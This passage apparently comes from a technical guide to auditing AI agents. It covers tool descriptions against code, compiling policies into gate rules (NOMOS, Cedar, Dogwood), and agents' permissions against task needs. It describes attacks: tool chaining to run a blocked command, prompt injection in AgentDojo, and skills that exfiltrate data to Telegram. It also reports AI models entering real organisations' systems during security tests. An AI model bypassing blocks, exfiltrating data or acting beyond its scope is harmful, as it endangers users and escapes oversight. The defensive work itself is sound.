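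In a later analysis, *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for security flaws in a still larger number of tools. Their program, SCAN-MCP, checked 90,200 tools on 10,121 servers and reported 27,123 possible flaws. On a sample of 100 servers, they tried to reproduce each reported flaw in an isolated machine and succeeded with 124 of 150, a precision of 83%. Precision on the same servers fell to 21% when they removed the step that first extracts each tool's functions and helpers.

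Zha and colleagues also tried mcp-scanner, a program from Cisco, in a mode that compares each tool's code with its description. It made two reports on the 100 servers, both false. At DCIChecker's rate, about 75 of the 754 tools on those servers would be flagged. The gap shows that a clean result is weak evidence that descriptions match code until someone has measured the checker's recall. It doesn't show that mismatches are rare, because mcp-scanner is a security tool and may ignore harmless mismatches, and Zha and colleagues counted a report as correct only if they could reproduce its effect.

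SCAN-MCP also finds flaws that can't be found by comparing one tool with its own description. One server has a tool that runs commands but blocks dangerous ones, such as the command for deleting files, and another tool that writes files. Even if both descriptions are accurate, an attacker can have the agent write the blocked command into a script and then run the script. On the sampled servers, Zha and colleagues confirmed 19 flaws that depended on a sequence of tools, and they could not get the same effect from the last tool alone in any of them.

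### Judging the text without the code

Some studies assess only how well a description is written, and a well-written description can still be false. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, had three models score 856 descriptions on six qualities, such as a clear purpose, stated limitations and explained arguments. Of these descriptions, 97.1% fell short on at least one quality and 56% didn't state their purpose clearly. Like the style warnings on system prompts, faults this common don't help much in deciding what to read first.

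Hasan and colleagues found that expanding tool descriptions to cover all the qualities raised the task completion rate by a median of 5.85 percentage points. It also increased the number of steps by 67% and made results worse in 16.67% of cases. Shorter versions often did as well as the full ones, and leaving out the examples made no significant difference.

One of their examples suggests a check that takes little compute and doesn't need the code or a language model. The description of a Yahoo Finance tool includes an instruction to use either `period` or "start and end", but its list of arguments has neither a start nor an end. A program can extract the argument names from a description and look for each one in the schema, just as it looks for file paths in a project.

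A well-written description also gives a tool an advantage over competing tools. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini choose among servers with equivalent functions, it chose the one with the best-written description 72% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A developer who wants agents to use a tool therefore has a reason to make its description attractive, and the model can't verify its claims.

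### How often a mismatch makes an agent fail

A mismatch does harm only if the agent relies on it. In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in skills, which can contain scripts as well as instructions. They confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies in 575 skills. Some were between a document and the code, and others were between two documents or between the skill and its environment. They then built 49 tasks, each around one real inconsistency, and ran each task with the original skill and with a minimally repaired version.

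On a scale from 0 to 1, repairs raised the average score by 0.136 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.085 for Qwen3.6-35B and only 0.023 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agents read the skill in nearly all the runs, so the difference came from what they did next. The inconsistency led Haiku to fail in 30% of its runs and DeepSeek in 12%, because DeepSeek more often found a way around the problem.

Overclaiming caused 41 of the 97 failures of this kind, more than any other type. Agents coped better when the document contradicted the code, recovering in 13 of 18 cases. This is a reason to deal with overclaims early, but Fan and colleagues mostly left undeclared functions out of their audit because they considered them harmless, so the audit doesn't show how overclaims compare with undeclared functions.

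The failure rates don't apply directly to MCP tools. Fan and colleagues designed each task so that the easiest solution ran into the inconsistency, which makes failure more likely than in ordinary use. But an agent can open a skill's scripts and discover that a promised feature is missing, while it usually can't open an MCP tool's code. Some mismatches also produce no error to recover from. For example, an agent that calls `get_order` gets the right order back, but the false review mark stays in the database.

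### What reading the code leaves out

Many tools just call a service that runs elsewhere. If the shop's order service set the review mark each time it received a request, the code of `get_order` would contain only an ordinary lookup, and DCIChecker would have nothing to flag. When the service's code isn't available, the reviewer can look up a test order and compare its record before and after. This tests only one case, but it would have disproved row 3.

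A more basic limit is which programming languages a checker can analyze. DCIChecker analyzes only Python, and of the servers that Zha and colleagues collected, 44% contained Python and 57% contained TypeScript. SCAN-MCP covers more languages, but it can miss code that a program generates while running, and it can't analyze the contents of precompiled components. It failed to match 10.7% of the tools it discovered to their code and left them out of the analysis. A reviewer should list such tools as unchecked, because a report that only counts findings doesn't distinguish them from tools that passed.

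The result also applies only to the version of the code that the checker read, and the owner of a remote server can change a tool at any time. Shi and colleagues advise developers to update descriptions together with the code, and they want MCP server registries to require evidence that the two match before publication. A team that uses other people's tools can record which version it checked and repeat the comparison when the description or the code changes.

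## Checking that the tools can carry out a written policy

Accurate tool descriptions don't guarantee that the tools can carry out the policy. Row 5 of the refund agent's matrix is "Refund only after the return has arrived", but none of the agent's five tools reports whether a return has arrived. The agent therefore has to either refuse every refund or take the customer's word.

To find such problems, a reviewer can rewrite each sentence of the policy as a rule with a condition and a set of tools, then check whether the rule could ever work with the existing tools. *NOMOS*, published in October 2026, describes a compiler that does this. The compiler turns a policy document into rules for a gate, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and allows or refuses each call. The checks are useful even without a gate, because a rule that could never work usually points to a missing tool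 or a badly worded sentence.

### From a sentence to a rule

Each rule lists the tools it guards, its condition and the sentence it came from. A rule is either a forbidden rule, which blocks a call while its condition holds, or a precondition, which blocks a call until its condition holds. When the gate has no information about the condition, a precondition blocks every call and a forbidden rule blocks none.

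The gate relies only on tool results and the user's messages. It ignores the agent's statements, so an attacker can't get a payment through by using a malicious document to convince the agent that the user approved it.

A language model does only one step of the compiling. For each sentence, it chooses a condition from a fixed list and names the tools that the condition should guard. The list for three customer-service domains has 34 conditions, which people prepared in advance along with two tables:

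- **Enable** names the tools that can lift the block. For "customer not identified", these are the tools that identify customers.
- **Reads** names the arguments that the gate must look at to evaluate the condition.

The model reads the policy five times, and the compiler keeps a rule only if most of the readings produce it.

### The checks, line by line

An ordinary program tests each candidate rule, using the tool schemas, the two tables and a list of the tools that change data. It takes these steps in order:

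1. **Unknown condition.** Reject the rule if its condition isn't on the list. Otherwise, take the rule's type from the list, so that the model doesn't choose it.
2. **Condition that no tool can satisfy.** Reject the rule if Enable names tools for its condition and the agent has none of them.
3. **Unknown tools.** Keep only the guarded tools that exist. A rule for "all tools" survives only if its condition applies to the whole conversation, as the user's identity does.
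4. **Confirmation for reading.** If the condition is the user's confirmation, keep only the tools that change data.
5. **Missing argument.** Drop any tool that accepts none of the arguments in Reads.
6. **Tool that blocks its own release.** Drop any tool that Enable names for this condition.
7. **Nothing left.** Reject the rule if it no longer guards any tool. Otherwise, keep it.

If T is the set of guarded tools, π the condition and P_t the arguments of tool t, steps 5 and 6 are

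`T ← T \ {t : Reads[π] ≠ ∅ and Reads[π] ∩ P_t = ∅}`

`T ← T \ Enable[π]`

Every step just compares sets of names, so the whole check takes milliseconds.

### Three rows of the refund agent

Row 4, "Identify the customer before using any tool", becomes a rule that guards all five tools while the customer is unidentified. Enable lists `find_customer`, which the agent has, so the rule passes step 2. Steps 3 to 5 remove no tools from the rule, because it applies to the whole conversation, isn't about confirmation and reads no arguments. Step 6 removes `find_customer`, so the finished rule guards the other four.

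Without step 6, the gate would block `find_customer` too, and every conversation would fail at the first call. The sentence in row 4 may have worked for months in a prompt, because a model will probably infer the obvious exception, but a gate applies the sentence as written.

Suppose the person who prepared the tables listed a tool called `get_return_status` in row 5 for checking whether a return has arrived. The refund agent has no such tool, so step 2 rejects the rule. The shop now knows that it must add a tool, have staff confirm each return, or change the policy.

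That result depends on how the person filled in Enable. The entry is empty when no tool call is needed to lift the condition, and step 2 skips empty entries. Someone who looked only at the shop's five tools might leave the entry for row 5 empty too. The rule would then pass every step, even though it would refuse every refund if written as a precondition and allow every refund if written as a forbidden rule. The table should therefore list what is needed to establish each condition, even if the agent doesn't have it.

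Step 5 misses a problem with row 7, the limit of $200 per customer per day. To apply this limit, the gate needs to know the customer and the amount, but `issue_refund` takes only the amount. The tool still passes step 5, which drops a tool only if it accepts none of the listed arguments. A reviewer should check that a tool accepts all the listed arguments, unless they are alternatives.

### Defects in two customer-service policies

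The researchers compiled the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, the same two that Cao audited for gaps. A small open model, Gemma 4 26B, proposed the rules.

| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Condition that no tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| "All tools" where the condition doesn't apply to all | 11 | 2 |
| Confirmation required for reading | 5 | 0 |
| Missing argument | 8 | 1 |
| Tool that blocks its own release | 0 | 4 |
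| Nonexistent tool to guard | 0 | 0 |
| Total defective candidates | 29 of 79 (37%) | 7 of 53 (13%) |

The retail deadlock was the same as in row 4. The policy requires the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation, and the candidate rule blocked the two tools that do so. In the airline domain, a confirmation rule covered eight tools that only look up information or do calculations, so a customer would have had to approve a flight status check.

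No candidate tried to guard a tool that didn't exist. Missing tools came up only in Enable, where, for example, airline rules required authentication although the airline agent has no tool for it. Looking up the names of the guarded tools would therefore not have exposed these faults.

The totals overstate the number of separate mistakes, because the model can repeat the same mistake in each of its five readings. For example, five of the eight missing-argument cases attached the same insurance clause to the tool for changing flights. After repairs, merging and voting, only 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained.

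A more useful measure is how many unworkable rules a team would have installed without the checks. On a separate set of candidates, the compiler with its checks turned off produced 14 airline rules and 5 retail rules, but 8 of the airline rules and 3 of the retail rules could never work. With the checks on, it produced 8 airline rules and 4 retail rules, all workable. This is expected, because the test for "could never work" looks for the same faults that the checks remove. The results without the checks show that more than half the rules would have been faulty.

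The checks are still needed with a larger model. When a frontier model read the airline policy, 6 of its 91 candidate rules needed an argument that the tool lacked. Another rule required authentication before any of the 14 airline tools could be used, and would have blocked every call. The gate caught that rule by repeating some of the checks when it loaded the rules.

### Faults that pass the checks

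Two rules can each pass step 6 and still deadlock together. Suppose the shop adds the instruction "Look up the order before searching for a customer" to stop the agent from browsing customer records. The new rule blocks `find_customer` until the agent has called `get_order`, and row 4's rule blocks `get_order` until the agent has called `find_customer`. Each rule passes because it doesn't block the call that would lift it, but together they prevent the agent from calling either tool. The researchers built a pair of rules with this fault, and the gate loaded them without a warning.

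A reviewer can find joint deadlocks by listing the tools the agent can ever reach. The list starts with the tools that no rule guards. The reviewer then adds each tool whose conditions the user or a tool already on the list can satisfy, and repeats this until the list stops growing. The shop's two rules guard all five tools, so the list starts empty and stays empty.

The checks also can't tell whether a rule means the same as the policy sentence it came from. The compiler turned the airline's ban on modifying basic economy flights into a rule against using the flight-change tool on basic economy bookings. But the agent uses the same tool to change cabins, which the policy allows even for basic economy. In a replay of successful runs, the rule blocked 15 calls, all of which tried to change only the cabin. At least four of those calls should have been allowed. A language model acting as judge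 objected to the other 11, but for reasons the rule doesn't cover, such as the price.

The researchers' hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets didn't reveal it. Because of this misreading, the rule also blocks the upgrade that, in Cao's example, might let a customer change flights afterwards, although the airline's policy leaves open whether this is allowed.

Finally, the checks can't catch problems in a policy sentence that the compiler never turned into a rule. The compiler found candidate rules in only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. A reviewer can use the traceability matrix to find policy rows that have no compiled rule and ask why.

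### Replaying the rules on recorded runs

A replay test applies the rules to recordings of the agent working without a gate and counts which calls they would have refused. *NOMOS* uses only the runs in which the agent completed its task and calculates a rate for each pair of a rule and a tool:

`refusal rate = refused calls to the tool ÷ all calls to the tool`

If a rule refuses nearly every call to a tool in runs that ended well, the rule is probably wrong.

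The test's one clear success came from a telecom policy that requires agents to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a rule that forbade payment requests when the bill was overdue, the only time an agent should send them. The rule passed every static check because its condition, tool and arguments all existed. In the replay, it refused 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%). The same condition guarded the tool for restoring a phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls. The right repair was to remove the condition from the payment tool and keep it on the line-restoring tool.

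The researchers flag any pair with a refusal rate of at least 90%. They set the threshold below 100% because the reversed rule let two requests through. They had only one known error to base it on, so it is unclear how many errors it would miss. It did not flag the basic-economy rule, which interfered with cabin changes but refused too small a share of all calls. No pair in the airline or retail domain reached the threshold. The highest refusal rate was 5 of 6 calls, for the rule that requires confirmation before a booking.

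The test also can't distinguish a good rule from one that never takes effect, because a good rule may also refuse nothing in the recordings. In another experiment, the compiler attached a check on the argument `recipient` to messaging tools that have no such argument. Those rules never refused a call, and 15 of 105 attacks on a simulated Slack workspace succeeded through tools the rules were supposed to guard. A reviewer can look for such rules by adding an invented violation to the recordings, such as a refund for an item the customer kept, and checking whether the gate refuses it.

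Replay lies between static checking and monitoring. The gate checks real calls in the order the agent made them, as in monitoring, but no customer is affected and nobody runs the agent again. Replay does need recordings of earlier runs, and it tests only what the agent did in them. One of the 16 airline pairs never came up in a successful run, so replay gave no result for it. The recording also continues unchanged after a refusal, whereas a live agent might ask for the missing confirmation and try again, so the rates don't predict how often a live agent would fail.

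Bedrock AgentCore, the platform for running agents from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, includes a step that is closer to monitoring. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a team can log a policy's decisions without enforcing them while the agent works, and start enforcing the policy later.

### What enforcement does to violations and ordinary work

The researchers then ran the agent with the gate in place. They counted violations with separate hand-written rules that cover 16 airline clauses and 11 retail clauses.

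| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that changed data | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls that broke the policy | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Successful runs | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Successful runs without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

Many of the original violations depend on a strict reading of the policies, in which each change needs its own confirmation. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the violation rates without the gate fall to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for retail. The gate still reduces them to 2.6% and 5.3%. Of the 40 violations that remained in retail under the strict reading, 21 broke one of two clauses that the compiler did not turn into rules.

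The success rates need more caution. Neither change in overall success is statistically significant for a single attempt, although the airline agent became significantly more likely to succeed on two, three or four attempts at the same task. With a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, airline success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, but the agent made only 28 changes to data in 250 runs. Since 46.8% is 117 runs, the agent changed nothing in at least 89 of the successful ones. Evidently many airline tasks are best handled by leaving the booking unchanged, and a gate that mostly blocks changes does well on those.

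The disruption to legitimate work is clearer in AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. It has no written policies, so the researchers wrote one page of rules for each of its four settings and compiled them.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded, no gate | With gate | Ordinary tasks completed, no gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
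| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office workspace | 7.3% | 0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The losses in banking and travel were within the margin of error, but the agent lost most of its usefulness on Slack. The central rule lets it write only to people, channels and addresses that the user has named. Slack users often ask for things like a summary of an article a colleague posted, which requires the agent to open a link it found itself. The gate can't distinguish that link from one an attacker planted.

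None of the seven steps would catch this, because the rule works as intended. The organisation has to decide whether the protection is worth the loss of usefulness, which it can measure only by trying ordinary tasks with the rules switched on. A refund agent should lose less, since customers usually name the order they are asking about.

### Translating the policy into Cedar

Another approach is to write the rules in a formal language that comes with its own proof tools. Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed, has permit rules, which allow a request under stated conditions, and forbid rules, which override any permit. It denies any request that no rule permits. Because the language has no loops and no memory, a program can turn a rule into a formula and prove facts about every possible request instead of testing a few.

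AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes the process:

1. A language model translates the written policy into Cedar.
2. A program generates a schema from the agent's tools and checks the rules against it. As AWS's *Schema constraints* explains, each MCP tool becomes an action and each of its arguments gets a type, so a rule that names a missing tool or argument fails here.
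3. Cedar Analysis, an automated reasoning program, looks for rules that allow everything or nothing. The model uses the results to correct its translation.
4. When the team attaches the rules to the gateway that carries the agent's tool calls, Cedar Analysis examines them together. If it finds a conflict, the gateway rejects the set and returns an explanation.

AWS gives an example of each fault.

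| Fault | Example | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Never allows | Permit refunds if the customer's tier is Gold and Platinum | No customer has both tiers, and the author meant "or" |
| Always allows | Permit a bulk discount for at least 100 items or for fewer than 100 | Every order meets one of the conditions |
| Conflict | Permit Gold customers' refunds under $100, but forbid Gold and Platinum refunds under $500 | The forbid always wins, so the permit has no effect |

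Cedar Analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In another of AWS's examples, an editor adds a quantity limit to an exception that blocks discounts on limited-edition products. This narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the edit looks stricter. Cedar Analysis reports that the new version is more permissive.

The NOMOS checks would find none of the three faults in the table, because they treat each condition as a name and don't examine its logic. Cedar's proofs, however, would miss the deadlock in row 4. A Cedar rule that forbids every tool until the customer is identified is neither impossible nor always true, since some possible requests come from identified customers. Cedar analyzes one request at a time, and neither the rule nor the schema records that only `find_customer` can identify a customer. The Enable table does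 record this, so a team that uses Cedar should still run steps 2 and 6, by hand if necessary.

A set of rules can also pass Cedar's checks and still block nearly all useful work. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translated an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent into Cedar. Their system checks syntax, the schema, contradictions and empty rules, and uses a language model to judge whether the rules match the policy text. When they replayed recorded runs across three versions of the tools, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent doing ordinary tasks tried to change a record.

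Mondl and colleagues present this as evidence of broad coverage, since earlier researchers had coded only 23 of the 88 rules by hand. But they measured how much the rules block, not whether the agent could still do its job. The figures would look much the same whether nearly every run broke the policy or the rules were too strict for any ordinary run to satisfy. Looking separately at the successful runs, as in the NOMOS replay, would help distinguish these cases.

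Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, deal with this problem by writing down what a policy must allow as well as what it must not. Their main example is a musician who shares an album with her band and her producer, except for tracks under embargo. A model first translates each sentence into a small condition, and a reviewer approves the conditions one by one. From these, a program calculates floors, which are requests that the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow. If L is everything in the floors and U everything within the ceilings, the finished policy must satisfy

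`L ⊆ allowed requests ⊆ U`

for each kind of request. A model then writes the policy and a verifier tests it. When a test fails, the verifier reports whether the policy is too loose or too strict and usually supplies a specific request as proof. With the embargo rule removed, for example, it returned the case of the producer downloading an embargoed track.

### Rules that depend on earlier calls

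Rows 4 and 5 depend on earlier events, which Cedar alone can't take into account. In mid-2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that adds conditions on the agent's previous calls. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the examples of requiring approval before a transfer and keeping a running total under a budget. A Dogwood policy for row 4 could refuse a refund unless `find_customer` had already returned a result in the same session. Row 5 would still fail, because it needs a result that no tool returns.

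InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's analysis tools don't work on the conditions Dogwood adds, so a team loses the proofs for its rules about order and running totals. Such rules are easy to get wrong. Suppose a policy caps total transfers at $5,000 and the agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. Two valid Dogwood rules that differ by one word would handle this differently. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has finished yet, while a rule that adds up requested transfers refuses the third.

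Some sentences can't become rules in any form. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes four kinds, and three of them occur in the refund agent's matrix:

- **No action to judge.** Row 8, "Be gentle with upset customers", doesn't concern any particular call.
- **A request to do something.** Row 2b calls for a receipt after every refund. A gate can allow or refuse an email but can't send one.
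- **Facts outside the session.** Row 7 limits a customer's refunds over a whole day, and Dogwood's history covers only the current session. A customer who starts a second conversation starts again from zero.
- **Something the language can't express.** Dogwood has no calendar of public holidays, so it can't enforce a ban on refunds on those days.

AWS's translator returns such sentences in a separate list. This is safer than forcing a translation, which might pass validation but enforce a different rule. The reviewer can then decide whether each sentence belongs in the prompt, in a tool's code or with a member of staff.

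### What a proof leaves unproved

A proof about a Cedar rule covers every request that the schema can describe, but it doesn't show that the rule matches the meaning of the original sentence. Vatsa and colleagues tested this on 200 written requirements, each with a correct policy to compare against. Their system produced 197 policies, and the verifier proved that all of them lay between their floors and ceilings. Yet 19 of them differed from the correct policy because the floors or ceilings were themselves wrong. In 17 of the 19, a floor required the policy to allow something it should have denied.

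The system still did better than the same model writing policies directly, matching the correct policy in 178 of 200 cases compared with 132. But a language model had written the requirements from structured specifications, so they were clearer than most real policies, and the system may make more mistakes on real ones.

Errors can also come from the vocabulary. In the album example, the schema might record that a user has the role "band member" without recording which band. A rule based on that role would let members of any band download the album, and no later proof could reveal the mistake, because the schema can't distinguish one band's members from another's.

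A proof also does not establish that the facts are true. Even if the shop adds a tool that reports returns, the gate will allow refunds for items customers kept if the warehouse database marks every parcel as received.

AWS returns each generated rule next to the sentence it came from and leaves the final judgement to the document's owner. The owner may find Cedar hard to read, or may approve a plausible rule too quickly. It helps if they decide a few specific cases before seeing what the rule would do. For row 5, these could include a parcel still in transit, a parcel the courier has lost, and an order the customer has only half returned.

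## Comparing permissions with what the task needs

The refund agent's tools all reach the shop's records through one database login, which can change any order and delete any customer. A gate that enforces the written policy doesn't change the login's permissions, because it controls only the tool calls that pass through it. To find out whether the login allows too much or too little, a reviewer compares three sets: the permissions the task needs (N), the permissions the agent has been granted (G), and the actions its instructions forbid (F).

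- `N \ G`, needed but not granted, gives the tasks that will fail.
- `G \ N`, granted but not needed, is over-permission.
- `F ∩ G`, forbidden but granted, gives the prohibitions that rest on the model's obedience alone.

Each entry should name a specific action and what it acts on. "Write to the database" is too coarse, because a refund agent has to write some things and must not write others.

| Permission | Needed | Granted | Forbidden | Result |
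|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read customers and orders | Yes | Yes | No | Fits |
| Record a refund | Yes | Yes | No | Fits |
| Read whether a return has arrived | Yes | No | No | Refunds fail |
| Change an order's address | No | Yes | Yes (row 6) | Over-permission, and the ban rests on obedience |
| Delete a customer | No | Yes | No | Over-permission |

Row 6 matters even though no tool is meant to change addresses. A bug could let text in a tool's argument alter a database query, and any tool added later will use the same login. The shop can't remove all write access to orders if `issue_refund` records each refund in the order's status field. But many databases can limit a login to particular columns, so the administrator can keep write access to the status column and remove it from the rest of the order. Row 6 can stay in the prompt so that the agent passes address changes to staff instead of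 trying to make them and failing.

The reviewer then asks why the agent has `delete_customer`. Suppose a developer copied the tool list from an agent that handles requests to erase personal data. The shop removes the tool from the refund agent's list and withdraws the login's permission to delete customers. Adding "Never delete customers" to the prompt would be a weaker fix, because the agent could still delete customers if the model didn't follow the instruction.

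If the shop adds a `get_return_status` tool to make row 5 workable, it must also give the login the missing permission to read the warehouse records, or the tool will fail on its first call.

### Estimating what a task needs

An administrator can look up many of the permissions the shop has granted, but nobody keeps a list of the permissions a task needs. A reviewer can estimate them from text, code or past runs, and each source leads to different errors.

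Written instructions leave out routine steps. For example, "Refund the customer" doesn't mention reading the order first. Whoever wrote the instructions may also have told the agent to collect or send things that the user's request doesn't require.

Code shows which permissions a program uses, including undocumented ones, but the task may not need all of them. `get_order` wrote a review mark on each order before the shop repaired it, so an estimate based on the code would have listed that write as needed. Code also contains features that a particular agent never uses.

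Records of past runs show what the agent did, whether or not the task required it, and they miss rare tasks. If the agent reads archived orders only when a customer returns something after a year, removing every permission that went unused last month could break refunds for those returns.

### The precedent in phone apps

Security researchers met the same problem with Android apps, which request permissions such as access to the user's contacts. *WHYPER* (Pandita, Xiao and colleagues, 2013) presents a program that looks for sentences in an app's description that explain why the app needs a given permission. For each permission, the program has a model of the actions that apps commonly perform on the protected data. It analyses each sentence's grammar to check whether the sentence describes one of those actions. If no sentence does, the description gives no reason for the permission, and someone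 should look into it.

Working out which permissions a description implies requires attention to grammar and meaning, because keyword searches are unreliable. The slides *Text Analytics for Mobile App Security and Beyond* give the example of a sentence in an app description about sharing yoga exercises with friends by email and text message. The sentence implies access to contacts without using the word, so a search for "contact" would miss it. The same search would match "contact us with any questions", which doesn't imply that access.

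Pandita and colleagues report an average precision of 82.8% and recall of 81.5% on about 600 app descriptions, for three permissions covering the address book, the calendar and audio recording. These figures are for finding explanations of permissions, not for finding over-permission. A missed explanation may make a justified permission look unjustified, and a sentence wrongly accepted as an explanation may hide a real over-permission.

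Starting from each permission and looking for the sentence that justifies it also works well for agents. A reviewer can do this by reading down the columns of the traceability matrix. But a permission can have a stated reason without being necessary. The yoga app could open the phone's own email program and let the user choose the recipient there, without reading the contacts. An app's description also covers a fairly fixed set of features, while an agent may get a different request every time.

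### Removing an action to see whether the task still works

In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) deal with changing requests by judging each action against the specific request being handled. They studied skills, which can bundle scripts with instructions. One skill records sessions of focused work on the user's machine and charts them. When a user asks for the last week's chart, the skill also has the agent send the report to an outside account on the messaging service Telegram and collect the machine's network settings and command history for sending. Sending the report could be legitimate if the user had asked to share it.

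An action a is excessive for a request p if

`not authorised(a, p) or unnecessary(a, p)`

An action is unnecessary if the agent can still do what the user asked without it. The "or" makes the test broader than `G \ N`, because an action that the task needs still counts if the user's request didn't authorise it. The test is also narrower in one way, because it covers only actions that a skill leads the agent to take. It wouldn't flag an unused permission, like the one behind `delete_customer`.

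SkillScope, the program that applies this definition, works in five steps:

1. Build a graph of the steps in the instructions and the operations in the scripts, with links for their order, the data they pass on and the scripts they call.
2. Have a language model compare each action with the skill's stated purpose and keep the doubtful ones as candidates.
3. Trace the paths through the graph that reach each candidate, and have a model write a user request for each path, with sample files if necessary.
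4. Run each request twice in an isolated environment, once with the candidate action and once without it.
5. Have a model judge whether the request authorised the action, and whether the second run still did what the user asked.

Wu and colleagues applied this to 68,312 skills from public marketplaces. They found at least one candidate excessive action in 8,328 skills, and the runs confirmed excessive actions in 6,590, or 9.6% of all the skills. The excessive actions came from the instructions in 5,541 of the confirmed skills and from the scripts in 1,498, with 449 skills in both groups. The user's request is therefore a better measure of need than a skill's own instructions, which would lead a reviewer to approve most of the excess.

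To test SkillScope's accuracy, the researchers labelled 200 skills by hand, half of which had excessive actions. They also tried versions of SkillScope with one part replaced by something simpler.

| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 94.1% | 95% |
| A model reads the raw files, without the graph | 74.5% | 73% |
| Requests based only on the skill's description | 89.4% | 76% |
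| A model judges necessity without running anything | 76.6% | 82% |

The last version, which is the closest to a static check, missed 18 of the 100 skills with excessive actions and wrongly flagged 25 of the others. Test runs can miss actions that their requests never trigger, as happened in the version with a narrower set of requests based only on the description.

The complete method wrongly flagged 6 of the 100 harmless skills. If it did so at the same rate across the marketplaces, about 3,900 of the 6,590 confirmed skills would be false alarms. A manual check of 300 confirmed skills upheld 94% after weighting, which implies fewer than 400 false alarms. The estimates may differ because the harmless skills in the labelled set were unusually hard to judge, since the researchers chose the set to cover many kinds of operation. People who review only flagged skills may also be inclined to agree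 with the flag.

When Wu and colleagues removed the confirmed excessive actions from the skills, the agent could complete only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks, because an action that is excessive for one request may be the purpose of another. When they instead made each action conditional on the user's request, the agent completed all 249 tasks, and occurrences of excessive actions fell from 472 to 54.

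However, the conditions are sentences in the skill's instructions, and the model decides whether they apply. Some of the 54 remaining cases occurred because the agent overlooked the condition among the surrounding text. The repair puts the actions into `F ∩ G`, where the agent can still take them and has only been told when not to. A separate agent with its own login is safer for a serious action such as deleting a customer.

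### What configuration files show, and what they leave open

An agent's permissions seem easier to determine than what its task needs, since many of them are listed in configuration files. For *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) scanned 2,660 coding-agent setups and 511 collections of skills in public repositories.

| Finding | Setups affected |
|---|---|
| MCP server package with no fixed version | 260 (9.8%) |
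| Skill that preapproves broad use of tools | 101 (3.8%) |
| Settings that preapprove broad commands, such as any Python program | 67 (2.5%) |
| At least one of these | 409 (15.4%) |

Among the 1,063 setups that use MCP servers, 24.5% had a package with no fixed version. The publisher of such a server can change the code the agent runs without any change to the project's settings file. The shares describe only this collection, because the search favoured projects that advertise their agent tooling. A broad preapproval may also be deliberate.

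The files alone could not settle what an agent would really be able to do. That depends on several other facts:

- **The version of the agent.** Since version 2.1.257, Claude Code has ignored a project's request for `bypassPermissions`, a mode that skips approval prompts. The same line therefore has an effect on one developer's machine and none on another's.
- **Other rules.** A rule that denies a command or requires approval still applies when a skill preapproves the command, and it may be in a settings file outside the project.
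- **The sandbox and the credentials.** A preapproved command line can do little damage if it has no network connection, no passwords and no valuable files.
- **Whether the agent loads the file at all.**

A developer can also misunderstand what a setting does. In a Claude Code skill, the `allowed-tools` field lists the tools that the agent may use without asking. Leaving a tool off the list does not block it, so a developer cannot restrict a skill by writing a short list.

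Kapner and colleagues made a mistake of this kind themselves. Their scanner reported any setting that preapproved the file-search command `find` with a wildcard, because `find` has an option that runs other programs. According to Claude Code's documentation, however, such a wildcard doesn't preapprove that option. A second program, which they had written to audit the scanner, missed the error because it was built on the same assumption. Correcting the error removed 62 findings. A permission scanner therefore needs test cases from the real agent.

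Some grants are not listed in the agent's own configuration. An MCP server often has its own credentials for the service behind it, and *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that many servers don't check who is calling. In 2,846 of 6,137 servers (46.4%), authorisation was missing, or the server stored it once and reused it for later calls. If the shop's accountant authorises a payment server for a bookkeeping agent, the refund agent may be able to use that access too. On Android, by contrast, the operating system enforces permissions at fixed points for every app.

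### When the prompt was wrong about the network

Instructions may also contain statements about the agent's environment, such as "This is a test system" or "You have no internet access". These count as facts in the traceability matrix, and they can be wrong, just as a file path can.

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's network. According to Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, all four prompts said that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts said which systems were in scope.

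The same testing company, Irregular, built the environments for all four. Meta reported a similar case and, according to CTV News, explained that an error by Irregular had given the model unintended internet access. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes its customers' disclosures to the same underlying issue.

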